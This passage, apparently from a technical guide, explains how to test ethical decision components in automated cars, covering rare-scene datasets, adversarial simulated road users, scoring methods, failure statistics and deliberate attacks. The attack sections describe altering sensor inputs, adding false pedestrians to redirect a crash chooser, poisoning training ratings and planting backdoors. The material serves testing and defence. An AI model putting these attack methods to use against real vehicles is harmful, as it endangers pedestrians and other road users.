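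An *unfamiliar arrangement* combines ordinary objects in a way that does not appear in the training data. For example, a fifth pedestrian may step off the kerb when EthicAR's input has room for only four. Each person is easy to detect, but the network may never receive the position of the one who is moving.

In a *conflict between rules*, the car can't obey all of its rules at once. For example, a road worker may wave it through a red light, or it may have to mount an empty verge to avoid hitting a child. In *Learning to Drive Ethically*, the training reward deducts as many points for leaving the road as for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. EthicAR's separate cost for risk should still make it choose the verge, but a tester should run the scene to check.

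*Dash2Sim* (2026) divides rare scenes slightly differently, into unusual objects, road layouts, behaviour and weather, and notes that these often occur together. Rarity also depends on who collected the data. Night driving is not rare on the road, but *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) reports that night scenes count as rare in the KITScenes LongTail dataset because 88 per cent of the recordings are from daytime.

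### Mining recorded driving

The most direct way to find rare scenes is to search recordings of real traffic. Xu and colleagues searched 6,391,012 miles of driving. Fixed rules and a multimodal language model selected 6,888 miles, or about 0.1 per cent. People then kept about 30 per cent of that selection, leaving 0.03 per cent of the original driving. The published dataset has 4,021 segments of 20 seconds each, in eleven categories such as construction, cyclists and debris.

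Huang, Liu and colleagues collected 20,000 clips for *nuReasoning* (2026) from the logs of Motional, a company that develops automated cars. The language model Gemini 3.1 Pro used the front-camera video to rate each clip's difficulty from 1 to 10. Clips rated 5 or higher went to human experts, who confirmed 81.72 per cent of them. A clip with an unusual object qualified only if the object changed how the car drove, for instance by making it brake or change lanes.

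That requirement removes oddities that have no bearing on driving, but it can also remove the scenes a safety tester most wants. A clip of a car driving past a half-hidden child without slowing down probably won't qualify, because the car's behaviour doesn't change. Waymo's search can also miss relevant scenes because its rules rely on automatic object labels. A pedestrian whom the labelling software missed can't trigger the rule for pedestrians. A tester can estimate how much a filter misses by having people review a random sample of the rejected driving.

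Recordings also show only the places where the cars drove, which for nuReasoning were four American cities. *Autonomous Driving Research Requires a Community-Driven Data Paradigm* (2026) reports that SAM3, a model that outlines objects in images, failed on objects that are common in some less-used datasets but absent from the standard ones.

Xu and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to rate the rarity of scenes in several datasets, and their own dataset scored well above the others. But they had also used Gemini to search for some of their scenes, so their dataset may have scored higher partly because related models classify the same scenes as unusual.

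### Editing and generating scenes

A tester can also add events to a recorded scene. For *Agent-driven Long-tail Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2026), annotators listed about 80 types of rare event from their own driving experience. They dropped those that depended mainly on appearance, such as snow-covered roads, potholes and small debris, because the simulator could hardly reproduce them. They then placed each of the more than 50 remaining types in three to eight recorded scenes. The resulting scenes can test unfamiliar arrangements, but they include few unfamiliar objects and no types of added event that the annotators didn't think of.

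Other methods build the whole scene. *Dash2Sim* turns dashcam videos into simulated scenes, including a set devoted to roadworks. This widens the range of places, although people probably share dashcam videos of dramatic events more often than of quiet mistakes. *OpenLongTail* (2026) generates synthetic camera footage of rare events as training data. After training on two of its data mixtures, a driving model collided in 12.5 per cent of simulated complex intersections and in none of the cyclist scenes. That zero means little without the number of cyclist scenes tested. A generator is also limited by its training footage, so if that footage has no falling cyclists, its scenes probably won't either.

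### Road users trained to cause a crash

Another approach is to train a simulated road user to make the tested car fail. The road user could do this by ramming the car, but testers would learn nothing about the car's choices from such a crash. An early paper on this problem, *Generating Socially Acceptable Perturbations for Efficient Evaluation of Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2020), trained an attacking car that was rewarded only when the tested car was at fault.

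They judged fault by common-sense rules, such as not hitting anyone from behind and not cutting in recklessly. The attacker earned up to 1 point if the tested car caused a crash without trying to avoid it, and up to half a point if the tested car did try. The attacker lost points when another car was at fault.

The tested car had learned to drive on a simulated three-lane motorway. In a million runs with ten other cars and no attacker, it was at fault in 51 crashes and tried to avoid every one. With the attacker present, it was at fault in 1,172 crashes and made no attempt to avoid 821 of them. Another car was at fault in 657 further crashes. Zhang and colleagues count these as the tested car's responsibility, although under their own definitions the other car is responsible.

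Even the count of 1,172 failures depends on a legal choice. In 513 of them, two cars moved into the middle lane from opposite sides, and the researchers followed Chinese traffic law in blaming the car from the left. A tester who split the blame equally would have to reclassify over two-fifths of them.

The researchers trace some crashes to the tested car's training, which gave every collision the same penalty regardless of fault. In one run, the car was going to either hit the vehicle in front or be hit from behind, and it hit the vehicle in front. Its designers had made an ethical choice by leaving fault out of the penalty.

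An attacker of this kind exploits the weaknesses of one driving policy, so its scenes may be easy for another. It may also keep repeating one successful attack, so the tester should count the distinct kinds of failure as well as the crashes.

### Hidden road users and the time to react

*OnCue* (Ma, Song and colleagues, 2026) controls how much time the car has to react when a hidden road user comes into view. It starts from a recorded scene and a reference car that follows the recorded route. The tester picks the point where the road user will meet the reference car, and a reaction window, which is the time between the road user becoming visible and reaching that point. OnCue works backwards to find a hidden starting position, and a neural network then fills in the movement. In 90.1 to 96.6 per cent of the valid scenes, depending on the type of road user, the road user both became visible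 and reached the meeting point within 0.2 seconds of the requested times.

This method is also biased, because it works only on streets with a hiding place. For vehicles, only 13.4 per cent of the requests had a suitable starting position.

Ma and colleagues varied the warning time from one second to three. PDM-Closed, the ordinary planner from the perception tests, hit the emerging cyclist in 59.1 per cent of scenes with one second of warning and in 5.5 per cent with three. LatentDriver, a learned planner, did worse with more warning. In 29 scenes, it avoided the cyclist with one second of warning but hit them with three.

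LatentDriver seems to have avoided those short-window collisions by getting past before the cyclist arrived. In the same 29 scenes with three seconds of warning, it typically didn't brake. A test with only the one-second window would have counted these scenes as successes. The comparison doesn't completely isolate warning time, because road users also move more slowly when the window is longer.

When the researchers made the obstacles transparent, LatentDriver's collision rate in one group of pedestrian scenes stayed at 73.9 per cent. They suggest that its input, which covers a fixed area of 80 by 20 metres, also left out some visible people.

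The researchers then retrained LatentDriver with examples of successful avoidance. The table shows results for emerging road users whom a car could still avoid after they appeared, except in the last two columns, which cover all test scenes. The distance is how far the car drove with the emerging road user removed.

| Training | Hit the road user | Responded safely | Contact with others | Distance driven |
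|---|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 73.3% | 8.1% | 17.5% | 103.1 m |
| Retrained on recorded driving | 78.4% | 6.5% | 0.4% | 71.1 m |
| Retrained on recordings and OnCue examples | 23.7% | 37.8% | 4.6% | 58.4 m |

Compared with retraining on recordings alone, adding the OnCue examples cut collisions with the emerging road user by 54.8 percentage points. Slower driving explains part of this. The reduction was 35.1 points in scenes where the car retrained with OnCue examples drove at least as far as the car retrained on recordings alone. But contact with other road users rose from 0.4 to 4.6 per cent, so anyone testing an ethical component would need to know who was hit. Some of these contacts may be artificial, because the surrounding traffic replayed its recorded movements and couldn't make way for the car.

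### Scores on current datasets of rare scenes

WOD-E2E and nuReasoning both have published scores for planners. WOD-E2E compares a planner's path with paths that people rated from 0 to 10. nuReasoning scores planners from 0 to 100 on collisions, staying on the road, progress, comfort and similarity to the recorded driving.

| Dataset | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| WOD-E2E | Poutine, 2025 | 7.986 |
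| WOD-E2E | DriveMA-4B, May 2026 | 8.079 |
| WOD-E2E | Alpamayo 1.5 with an adjustable weight on its reasoning, October 2026 | 8.135 |
| nuReasoning | Alpamayo 1.5, with no training on this dataset | 50.45 |
| nuReasoning | nuVLA, trained on paths only | 64.98 |
| nuReasoning | nuVLA, trained on paths and written reasoning | 73.09 |

The highest WOD-E2E score in the table comes from *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026), which describes it as the best among published methods. These scores look closer to perfect than they are, because a path far from every rated path still gets 4 points. *DriveMA* (2026) reports that its smaller model scored 7.251 on the "Spotlight" scenes, which Waymo selected as especially challenging, compared with 8.060 overall.

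Both datasets use open-loop tests, and Huang and colleagues warn that their clips don't represent everyday driving.

### Judge a choice when no answer is agreed

In an unusual scene, the recorded driver's path may be one of several good choices, or it may not be a good one. A tester can judge the component's choice in four ways, each with different weaknesses.

*Hard limits* rule out certain outcomes whatever else the car does well. Huang and colleagues calculate their score as

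score = collision × road area × (0.3 × progress + 0.2 × comfort + 0.5 × similarity to the recorded driver)

The score's first two terms multiply everything else, so a smooth ride can't make up for a crash. But the road-area term also penalises a car that drives onto an empty verge to avoid a child. Xu and colleagues raise the same objection to an earlier score. A hard limit works best for outcomes nobody would defend, such as hitting a pedestrian when the next lane was clear.

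*Ranges of acceptable action* allow for several good answers. In WOD-E2E, people rate three different paths for each scene, and a planner whose path is close enough to one of them gets that path's rating. At 11 metres per second or more, the planner's path can differ by up to 1 metre sideways and 4 metres lengthways after three seconds. This is too generous beside a cyclist, because if a path that passes 1.2 metres from her is rated 10, a path that passes 0.2 metres from her also gets 10 at that check. An ethical test could use a range that is narrower towards the cyclist than away from her.

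The ratings also contain an ethical weighting. Raters start at 10 and normally deduct 2 points for a safety violation and 1 each for unnecessary braking and inefficiency. A path with one safety violation can therefore score the same as a safe path that brakes unnecessarily and is inefficient.

*Creating Impactful Autonomous Driving Datasets* (2026) lists another way to compare several possible paths, a ranking score for KITScenes LongTail. Huang and colleagues instead label alternative actions as safe, suboptimal or unsafe. Before human correction, a language model's labels matched the experts' in 76.11 per cent of cases, so a tester shouldn't rely on the model alone.

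*Ratings by several people* show how much a judgment depends on who makes it. In *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026) showed annotators a planner's path beside a human driver's and asked whether the planner's path added a threat. Three researchers agreed in 79.31 per cent of cases. Annotators from outside the project agreed less often, partly because they found it hard to imagine the car's movement from a path drawn on an image.

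After verification and human review, the results were much worse than the WOD-E2E scores suggested. In 151 WOD-E2E scenes, 65 per cent of the paths from a rebuilt version of Poutine added at least one threat, as did 51 per cent of those from another planner, RAP. Even among the paths with the highest WOD-E2E scores, 40 per cent did. But "threat" was a broad category, which included poor driving quality, and annotators had to flag any plausible future danger. Collision threats appeared in 17 per cent of Poutine's paths and 9 per cent of RAP's.

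Sun and colleagues also excluded scenes whose future was obviously uncertain. This made the labels more consistent, but it probably removed some of the scenes where ethical judgment matters most. A tester who keeps such scenes should report the spread of ratings as well as the average. For example, ratings of 9, 9, 9, 2 and 2 have the same average as ratings of 6, 6, 6, 6 and 7, which is 6.2, but only the first set shows that people disagree about whether the choice is acceptable.

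*Comparison with the best avoidable outcome* means judging the car's choices against what it could have achieved. For each scene, OnCue tries up to 1,316 combinations of speed changes and swerves. It labels the scene "Reactive" if any of them avoids a collision after the road user appears. It labels the scene "Anticipatory" if they work only when the road user is visible earlier. In an Anticipatory scene, the car has to slow down before it sees anyone.

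To test an ethical component, a tester could calculate the harm from every manoeuvre instead of only checking for a collision. Suppose the car's choice causes a pedestrian a harm of 0.20, and the best alternative causes the car's occupants a harm of 0.05. The avoidable harm is the difference, 0.15. If every alternative causes at least 0.18, the avoidable harm is at most 0.02, and most of the harm is not evidence about the component's judgement.

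This standard can be too strict, because the search uses information about how everyone else will move. Delaying the alternatives makes it fairer. Ma and colleagues found that 78.1 per cent of their Reactive scenes still had a safe response when the car acted half a second late. The comparison also doesn't determine how to divide harm between people. If the manoeuvre with the lowest total harm puts all of it on a cyclist, the tester still needs a limit or a set of human ratings.

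### Replay dangerous moments during training

Developers can try to prevent failures in rare scenes by training on dangerous moments more often, as EthicAR's do. EthicAR stores moments from its simulated drives, and its dynamic replay gives each one a priority based on how wrong the network's predictions of reward and cost were:

priority = w₁ × |reward error| + w₂ × |cost error|

The weights are w₁ = r / (1 + r) and w₂ = 1 / (1 + r), where r is the reward error divided by the cost error, kept between 0.2 and 5. The larger error therefore gets the larger weight. Suppose an ordinary moment has a reward error of 1 and a cost error of 0.1, while a near miss has a reward error of 1 and a cost error of 5. Their priorities are 0.85 and 4.33. If the chance of selection is proportional to priority, training uses the near miss about five times as often as the ordinary moment.

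A correction then gives frequently selected moments less weight in each update. At full strength, it cancels the effect of the extra selection on average, so the replay helps the network learn more steadily from near misses but doesn't increase their overall weight.

The table shows the estimated risk to other road users for EthicAR and for the version without this replay, when the cost counts everyone's risk.

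| Cost limit | With dynamic replay | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.099 | 0.134 |
| 0.75 | 0.088 | 0.139 |
| 0.6 | 0.071 | 0.165 |

Without replay, a stricter limit increased the risk. During training with the limit at 1.0, the version without replay earned similar rewards but didn't keep its cost within the limit. Replay had a less consistent effect on the selfish networks, reducing the risk to others at two of the three limits.

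In one test scene, the car and an oncoming vehicle were both about to turn left across each other's path. The network trained with no risk cost yielded, but so late that it came within 0.4 seconds of a collision. The version without replay drove similarly, while full EthicAR kept the risk lowest throughout.

This is good evidence that replay helps a network learn from dangers it has encountered, but replay can't select events that aren't in memory. EthicAR can create new near misses by driving differently through its 1,300 recorded training scenes, but it can't add a wheelchair user who appears in none of them. In the scene with five pedestrians, even a recorded example might not help, because the network's input would still have only four places.

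The nuReasoning results suggest that the variety of recorded examples matters too. When Huang and colleagues limited roadworks to 20 per cent of the training clips, nuVLA's score fell from 73.09 to 68.12. The limit also made the training set smaller, so they couldn't tell which change caused the drop.

### What no failures in 75 scenes can show

EthicAR's researchers tested it on 75 scenes. Suppose a component makes no serious error in 75 independent scenes. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)⁷⁵. The highest rate that the result doesn't rule out at 95 per cent confidence is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

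(1 − p)⁷⁵ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/75) ≈ 0.039

A component that fails in 3.9 per cent of such scenes would therefore pass all 75 about once in twenty tests. With no failures, dividing 3 by the number of scenes gives roughly the upper limit on the failure rate. One failure in the 75 would raise that limit to about 6.2 per cent.

The limit is much weaker for any group that appears in few scenes. If only five of the 75 include a cyclist close to the car, the failure rate around cyclists could still be as high as 45 per cent even if all five choices were good. To show that the rate is below one in 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 scenes without a failure.

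The scenes must also be independent. Ten clips of the same cyclist on the same street are closer to one scene than to ten, and repeating a scene with different random sensor errors doesn't create a new one. Ma and colleagues ran 644 closed-loop tests drawn from 370 separate drives, and grouped the tests by drive when estimating the uncertainty in their comparison of reaction windows.

### From difficult scenes to a rate for real roads

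A test full of difficult scenes overstates how often a car would fail in ordinary traffic. To correct this, the tester multiplies the failure rate for each type of scene by that type's share of real driving, then adds the results.

Suppose half of the test scenes are rare ones like Waymo's and half are ordinary, and all are equally long. The component fails in 10 per cent of the rare scenes and 0.01 per cent of the ordinary ones, so its failure rate in the test is about 5 per cent. If rare scenes make up 0.03 per cent of real driving, the rate for real roads is

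0.0003 × 0.10 + 0.9997 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.00013

That is about 1.3 failures per 10,000 scenes, nearly 400 times lower than the raw test result. In this example, ordinary scenes cause about three-quarters of failures on real roads, so a tester who studied only rare scenes would miss most of the failures. But confirming that the failure rate in ordinary scenes is as low as 0.01 per cent would require testing about 30,000 of them without a failure.

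The weights can be wrong too. Waymo's 0.03 per cent includes only the rare driving that its search found. If the search missed as much as it found, the true share would be 0.06 per cent, and the rate for real roads would rise to about 1.6 per 10,000. The overall WOD-E2E score is the plain average of eleven category scores, so each category counts the same however often drivers meet it.

For generated scenes, the weight is the chance of the scene in real traffic divided by its chance in the test. If a pedestrian steps out with one second of warning in half of the generated scenes but in only 0.1 per cent of comparable real ones, each of those scenes gets a weight of 0.001 / 0.5, or 0.002. Given enough recordings, a tester can estimate the weight for a simple quantity such as warning time. If a road user in the test was trained to cause crashes, the tester may be unable to tell how often a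 real driver would behave like that. In that case, the tester can report which failures are possible and how much harm they cause, but not how often they would happen.

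## Test deliberate manipulation

A component that copes with random sensor error may still fail when an attacker chooses the error. No known study tests a direct attack on an ethical ranking. The experiments described here attacked ordinary driving policies and networks that predict how people will move, so their collision rates don't apply to an ethical component.

### State what the attacker can do

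A collision rate under attack means little unless the tester states what the attacker can tamper with, what they know, and how much they may change.

| What the attacker touches | Example | What to limit |
|---|---|---|
| A physical object | A printed patch beside the road, or a pedestrian's clothing | Size, place and number of objects |
| The sensor signal | False lidar returns | Where they appear and for how long |
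| The object list | A cyclist's position moved, or a pedestrian added | Distance moved, objects changed, time steps affected |
| The text prompt | A misleading sentence in a scene description | Length, and which facts must stay true |

An attack is *white-box* if the attacker has full access to the model's internal calculations and *black-box* otherwise. Fernández Llorca and colleagues expect real attackers to lack this access because carmakers keep their software secret. They still recommend that an independent body audit the model with full access, under confidentiality, so that the test covers the worst case.

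The *perturbation budget* is a tester's limit on how much or how often an attacker may alter the input. Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense*, limited both. Their driving policy received 26 numbers, two for the car's own speed and heading, and four for each of the six nearest vehicles. The attacker could change every number by up to a fixed amount, such as 0.03, in at most 5 of the 30 steps in a run.

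The paper doesn't convert 0.03 into metres, so it is hard to tell whether the change is small. The policy covers vehicles up to 200 metres away. If the software scales distances so that 200 metres equals 1, a budget of 0.03 allows an error of 6 metres and a budget of 0.05 allows 10. A tester should therefore state the budget in metres and metres per second, and compare it with the measured errors of the car's sensors.

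A limit on the size of each change also doesn't suit labels, since changing a pedestrian's label to "sign" isn't a matter of degree. The tester can instead limit how many objects the attacker may relabel, for example to one road user per scene. Fernández Llorca and colleagues report that there is no scientific consensus on which kind of limit suits automated cars, so it makes sense to try several.

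### Attack the choice as well as the car's safety

Wei and colleagues gave their attacker a reward of 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. This is sensible for finding crashes but would miss most attacks on an ethical choice. If an attack makes the car pass a cyclist at 30 centimetres instead of 1.5 metres without touching her, the attacker gets no reward. If a collision is unavoidable and the attack changes who is hit, the collision rate stays the same.

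The driving policy in that study couldn't reveal such a change anyway. Its input couldn't represent pedestrians or cyclists, and it controlled only acceleration, so it couldn't steer away from one person and towards another.

An attacker of an ethical component could have three other aims:

- *Shifting harm* means making the car choose a path that moves risk from one road user to another. The tester can score it as the true risk to the targeted person on the attacked path, minus the true risk to that person on the path the car would otherwise have taken.
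- *Lowering a person's rank* means making the component give someone less weight than it should, for example by changing their label. The tester can record the person's harm estimate or place in the ranking before and after the attack, even if the car's path doesn't change.
- *Forcing a needless stop* means making the car brake or wait when the true scene gives it no reason to. The tester can record how long it stops and the added risk to its occupants and to the people behind.

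As with random errors, the tester has to calculate risk from the true scene.

Tests could begin with two attacks on the planners described earlier. An attacker could add a false bystander to lower the Geisslinger planner's average risk, or fill EthicAR's four places for pedestrians and cyclists with false detections. Neither attack needs a small, precisely calculated change to a number, and tests that limit the size of each change would exclude both.

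### A crash chooser that counts pedestrians

*The Ethical Decision Head* (Mbrice, Ali and colleagues, 2026) describes the nearest published target for such attacks, a component that takes over from the car's ordinary software when braking can't prevent a collision. It chooses whether to keep straight, swerve left or swerve right. It takes 40 numbers as input, including the count of pedestrians in each direction. The researchers trained it with reinforcement learning on written-up crash scenes and don't report testing attacks on it.

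One version of this component aims to minimise the number of people hit. With three pedestrians ahead, two on the left and one on the right, a simple rule with that goal makes the car swerve right. If an attacker adds two false pedestrians on the right, changing only that count in the input from one to three, the car swerves left into two people.

Even on clean input, the learned component chose the action with the fewest casualties in only 17 of 40 test scenes (42.5 per cent). Swerving left was the right answer in half of the full set of 200 scenes, so a program that always swerved left would probably have done slightly better. A tester can't learn much from attacking a component that is mostly wrong on clean input, so the clean result has to come first.

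Mbrice and colleagues trained a second version to follow a Kantian rule, which they took to mean always keeping straight on. Training succeeded, and they treat this as a check on their software, since a program that ignored its input would do the same. Such a program would also score perfectly on every manipulation test, because it would keep straight on whether one person or twenty were ahead.

An attacker could also manipulate the component through its training data. Two people, both recruited from a college population, supplied the moral preferences by comparing pairs of outcomes. According to the researchers, these raters favoured self-sacrifice or inaction over redirecting harm, and the component learned to depart from minimising casualties in about half of the scenes. Accuracy rose substantially when the researchers removed the human feedback. Nobody was trying to deceive the component,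 but the result suggests that one dishonest rater of the two could have a large effect on whom it protects.

Someone who controls part of the training data could also install a *backdoor*, which changes the model's answer only when a chosen pattern is present. Fernández Llorca and colleagues warn that a model with a backdoor performs well until that pattern appears, so it could pass all the clean, noisy and rare-scene tests described so far. They know of no reported backdoor incident involving cars. Detecting backdoors is still an open problem, and they suggest that auditors try several detection methods based on different assumptions.

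### From constant interference to a few well-timed changes

Early attacks on learned driving policies continuously changed the driving environment or the policy's input. Wei and colleagues describe 2019 work in which one attacker altered the policy's observations and another changed the road's friction and the shape of its bumps. In a 2022 experiment, a fixed visual patch steered the victim's car towards a state the attacker had chosen. These experiments showed that an attacker could mislead a learned policy through its surroundings, but they provide little evidence about current systems.

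Later attackers also learn when to act. In *Sharpening the Spear* (Fan, Lei and Chang, 2025), the attacker observes the car's input and intended acceleration. At each step, it decides whether to use one of its few permitted alterations and selects a target acceleration. A separate search then looks for an alteration within the allowed limit that pushes the car towards that target. The search uses the driving policy itself, so this is a white-box attack.

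The researchers tested the attack in SUMO, a traffic simulator, on a left turn at a junction without traffic lights and on a merge from a slip road. In each run of up to 30 steps, the attacker could alter at most four steps and change each number by up to 0.05. The attacker made 2.7 to 3.1 alterations per run on average. The three driving policies in the table were trained with the widely used learning methods PPO, SAC and TD3.

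| Driving policy | Left turn: collisions without attack | Left turn: with attack | Merge: collisions without attack | Merge: with attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2% | 63.7% | 0% | 82.5% |
| SAC | 1% | 81.2% | 1% | 70.3% |
| TD3 | 1% | 80.5% | 0% | 56.0% |

A policy that almost never crashed on clean input crashed in most runs after about three changes. A test that altered steps at random might well have missed this, because few moments are dangerous.

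The driving policies may have been easy to attack. Fan and colleagues trained each policy for 14,000 time steps and each attacker for 512,000, about 37 times as many. A policy with more training, or one with a conventional safety check on its output, might have resisted the attacks better.

The collision rate also depended on the attacker. Against TD3 in the merge, an attacker trained without examples of earlier attacks caused collisions in 65.5 per cent of runs, compared with 56.0 per cent for the paper's proposed attacker. Testing with only the proposed attacker would have made the TD3 policy look safer than it was. Testers should run several attackers and report the worst result.

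### A few centimetres in a pedestrian's path

Fernández Llorca and colleagues show a network predicting reasonable paths for several people. After the observed movement is changed by less than 5 centimetres, it predicts that two of them will collide. The example probably comes from *Are socially-aware trajectory prediction models really socially-aware?* (2021), which presents an attack designed to cause such predictions. That paper reports that changes averaging less than 11 centimetres at least tripled the rate of predicted collisions in every predictor tested.

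People rarely walk into each other, so a predictor that forecasts such collisions has learned less about how people avoid each other than its ordinary accuracy suggests. The tested predictors failed in different ways. In one example, the S-LSTM predictor didn't change its forecast in response to the altered path, while two others moved their forecasts apart, but not far enough.

These collisions occurred only in the forecasts. The experiment didn't connect a predictor to a car, so it doesn't show that 5 centimetres can cause a crash. The error could still affect an ethical planner that relies on predicted positions. A false forecast that two pedestrians will collide might place one of them in the car's path, and the car would then give her more room while increasing the risk to someone else.

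The attack also searched only for changes that make the predictor forecast a danger that isn't there. For a decision component, missing a real danger is usually worse, so a tester should also look for small changes that make the predictor expect a pedestrian to wait when she is about to step out. The tester should report how the risk ranking of the candidate paths changes, since many forecast errors will not affect which path is chosen.

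### Train the policy against an attacker

The main defence is *adversarial training*, in which developers train the driving policy while an attacker alters its input. Wei and colleagues' version, CARRL, trains the attacker and the policy in turn, so that each faces a stronger opponent over time. Because attacked moments are rare, CARRL stores them separately and draws half of each training batch from them.

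They also limit how far the choice may move. The policy gives a probability to each possible acceleration, and training penalises it if these probabilities differ too much between the clean input and the altered one. Fan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles*, use a similar limit in a method called IGCARL:

average of (action on clean input − action on altered input)² ≤ 0.01

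IGCARL has a second limit, which discourages actions on clean input that the attacker's own network rates as likely to end in a collision.

Both studies used an unprotected left turn in SUMO. The table gives each defended policy's collision rate alongside that of an undefended PPO policy from the same study. The attacker could act in 5 of 30 steps against CARRL and in every step against IGCARL.

| Maximum change to each number | PPO, CARRL study | CARRL | PPO, IGCARL study | IGCARL |
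|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.01 | not tested | not tested | 58.7% | 4.0% |
| 0.03 | 82.2% | 3.7% | 96.5% | 25.5% |
| 0.05 | 87.3% | 4.4% | 99.0% | 12.8% |
| 0.07 | 90.0% | 38.7% | not tested | not tested |

Both defended policies crashed far less often than PPO, but CARRL's collision rate rose from 4.4 to 38.7 per cent at the largest budget. A developer who stopped testing at a budget of 0.05 might have concluded that CARRL was almost immune.

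The headline improvements are harder to compare because one is in percentage points and the other is relative. Wei and colleagues report that CARRL reduced collisions by at least 22.66 per cent compared with the best alternatives. This is the percentage-point difference between collision rates of 61.33 and 38.67 per cent, and the relative reduction is 37 per cent. The IGCARL paper reports a success rate at least 27.9 per cent higher than the best alternative. This is the relative difference between rates of 87.17 and 68.17 per cent, which are 19 percentage points apart.

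### Check whether the attack was strong enough

IGCARL's collision rate fell from 25.5 to 12.8 per cent when the attacker's budget rose from 0.03 to 0.05. An attacker with the larger budget can still make every change the smaller one allows, so the best possible attack can't become weaker. The spreads across training runs were below 2 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the drop. The attack at 0.05 was probably far weaker than the strongest available, and 12.8 per cent is better read as a lower bound on how often an attacker can make the policy crash.

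Fernández Llorca and colleagues' basic checks for an audit include whether a larger attack budget makes the attacker more successful and whether a very large one reduces the model to guessing. CARRL passes the first check over the three budgets tested. IGCARL fails it, as does DARRL, an earlier defended policy in the same study, whose collision rate fell from 42.8 to 31.8 per cent as the budget rose.

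At the smallest budget, IGCARL had no advantage over some simpler policies. It crashed in 4.0 per cent of runs, compared with 2.5 per cent for DARRL and 0.6 per cent for undefended SAC. These differences are within the spread between training runs, but they don't support the claim that IGCARL consistently outperforms DARRL.

The attacks did take some account of the defence, because the search for each alteration used the defended policy itself. But neither paper reports freezing the finished policy and training a new attacker against it. An attacker trained alongside a policy may keep repeating what worked earlier in training, and the policy may have learned to resist only that attacker. A fairer test would train several new attackers from different starting points, each with full access to the finished policy.

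In one of two other tests of IGCARL, Fan and colleagues pushed five sampled inputs in the direction that would change the policy's action most, and the action hardly changed. In the same test, undefended TD3 looked more stable than the other policies they compared with IGCARL, yet it crashed in 76.5 per cent of runs against the learned attacker at 0.05. A policy can therefore look stable at every sampled moment and still fail under a series of changes.

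The other test added random noise of size 0.05. IGCARL's action changed by at most 0.15, on a scale the paper doesn't explain. The noise was smaller than the attacker's changes could be, because the 0.05 limit applied to all the numbers together, while the attacker's limit applied to each number separately.

Even in clean runs, DARRL crashed 1.5 per cent of the time in the IGCARL study and 18.3 per cent of the time in the CARRL study, although the papers share several authors and use the same simulator and manoeuvre. A developer choosing a defence should therefore rerun the alternatives in one setting.

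### What a defence costs

CARRL and IGCARL both completed every clean run without a collision, but CARRL drove more slowly. It averaged 10.98 metres per second, 15 per cent slower than PPO's 12.97. IGCARL averaged 12.57 metres per second, about 4 per cent slower than PPO in IGCARL's own study.

Wei and colleagues describe the lower speed as a reasonable tradeoff for caution. The lower speed also makes it unclear how much of CARRL's protection comes from resisting the alterations and how much from driving slowly. A tester could find out by attacking an undefended policy limited to the same speed.

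A cautious car may also fail to finish its manoeuvre. When the attacker could act at every step, CARRL had 26.83 per cent fewer collisions than a version trained against constant attacks, but its success rate was 6.5 per cent lower. If both figures are percentage points, at least a third of CARRL's runs ended with neither a collision nor a completed turn, presumably because the car was still waiting or crossing. In the IGCARL study, about half of TD3's runs ended similarly under an attack at 0.03, and the average speed fell from 13.0 to 8.2 metres per second. Both attackers were trying to cause crashes, so an attacker trying to force needless stops could probably do so more often.

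Limiting how much an ethical component's choice may change can also make it ignore real differences. If training teaches the policy to act the same way when a vehicle's reported position shifts by 10 metres, it may also act the same way when the vehicle really is 10 metres closer. The crash chooser that always keeps straight on meets such a limit because its choice never changes. After adversarial training, a tester should therefore repeat the scenes in which the choice ought to change, using true differences about as large as the attack budget.

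Adversarial training also protects a policy only against the kind of aim the attacker had in training. CARRL and IGCARL learned to avoid collisions with other vehicles, and nothing in their training would discourage a policy from protecting its own vehicle by passing closer to a pedestrian. A developer of an ethical component would have to train it against attackers who shift harm, lower a person's rank or force a stop, then test it with attackers and scenes not used in training.

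### Whether anyone could do this on a road

A common objection is that these attacks need conditions an attacker would never have. In the SUMO experiments, the attacker read the policy's internal calculations, changed its input directly and chose exactly when to attack. On a road, an attacker would have to break into the car's software or find a physical object that produced the same errors through the sensors. Fan and colleagues write that physical attacks such as patches are expensive to deploy, depend on conditions in the environment and often don't work on other systems. Fernández Llorca and colleagues contrast the many academic attacks with the few real incidents.

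The paper gives little physical evidence. Of the poisoning and backdoor attacks on automated driving that it lists, only one is marked as tested on a vehicle, and that attack produced wrong lane detections on a small testbed. The paper also notes that some attacks may go undetected, so the lack of reported incidents is only weak evidence that none has happened.

Using several sensors should make deception harder, because the attacker has to keep the camera and lidar data consistent. Software that tracks vehicles over time might also reject a vehicle that suddenly appears to jump 10 metres. But extra sensors don't guarantee protection. InterFuser had both cameras and lidar, and random specks in the camera image alone still cut its score sharply, although that test didn't involve a deliberate attack.

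The objection is a good reason not to treat an 80 per cent collision rate as a forecast for real traffic, but a weaker reason to skip the tests, because a search with full access can find dangerous input errors that might also occur by accident. Some attacks on ethical choices would also need much less skill than the SUMO attacks. In Koopman's example of hospital scrubs, a pedestrian only has to change clothes, and every sensor will report the clothes correctly.

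A tester with limited time could therefore begin with simple physical changes, such as clothing, carried objects and dummies at the roadside, and record whether they change whom the car protects. The tester can then run white-box attacks on the object list, starting with perturbations the size of the sensors' measured errors and increasing them until the component fails. Fernández Llorca and colleagues advise keeping the audit's tests secret, so that developers can't tune their models to pass, and repeating the audit after every significant update.

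## Compare the tests with the record on public roads

Automated cars on public roads have mislabeled objects, failed to detect them and encountered rare scenes. None of the cars described here is known to rank people by harm as the Geisslinger planner does, so these incidents are evidence about ordinary driving software. They still help check the tests, because a test that would have missed a fault seen on a real street would probably miss a similar fault in an ethical component.

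### How to read an incident

For each incident, a tester can ask what the sensors detected, how the software labelled it, which action it selected, and which test would have exposed the fault. From the answers, the tester can also tell whether perception or decision-making needs fixing.

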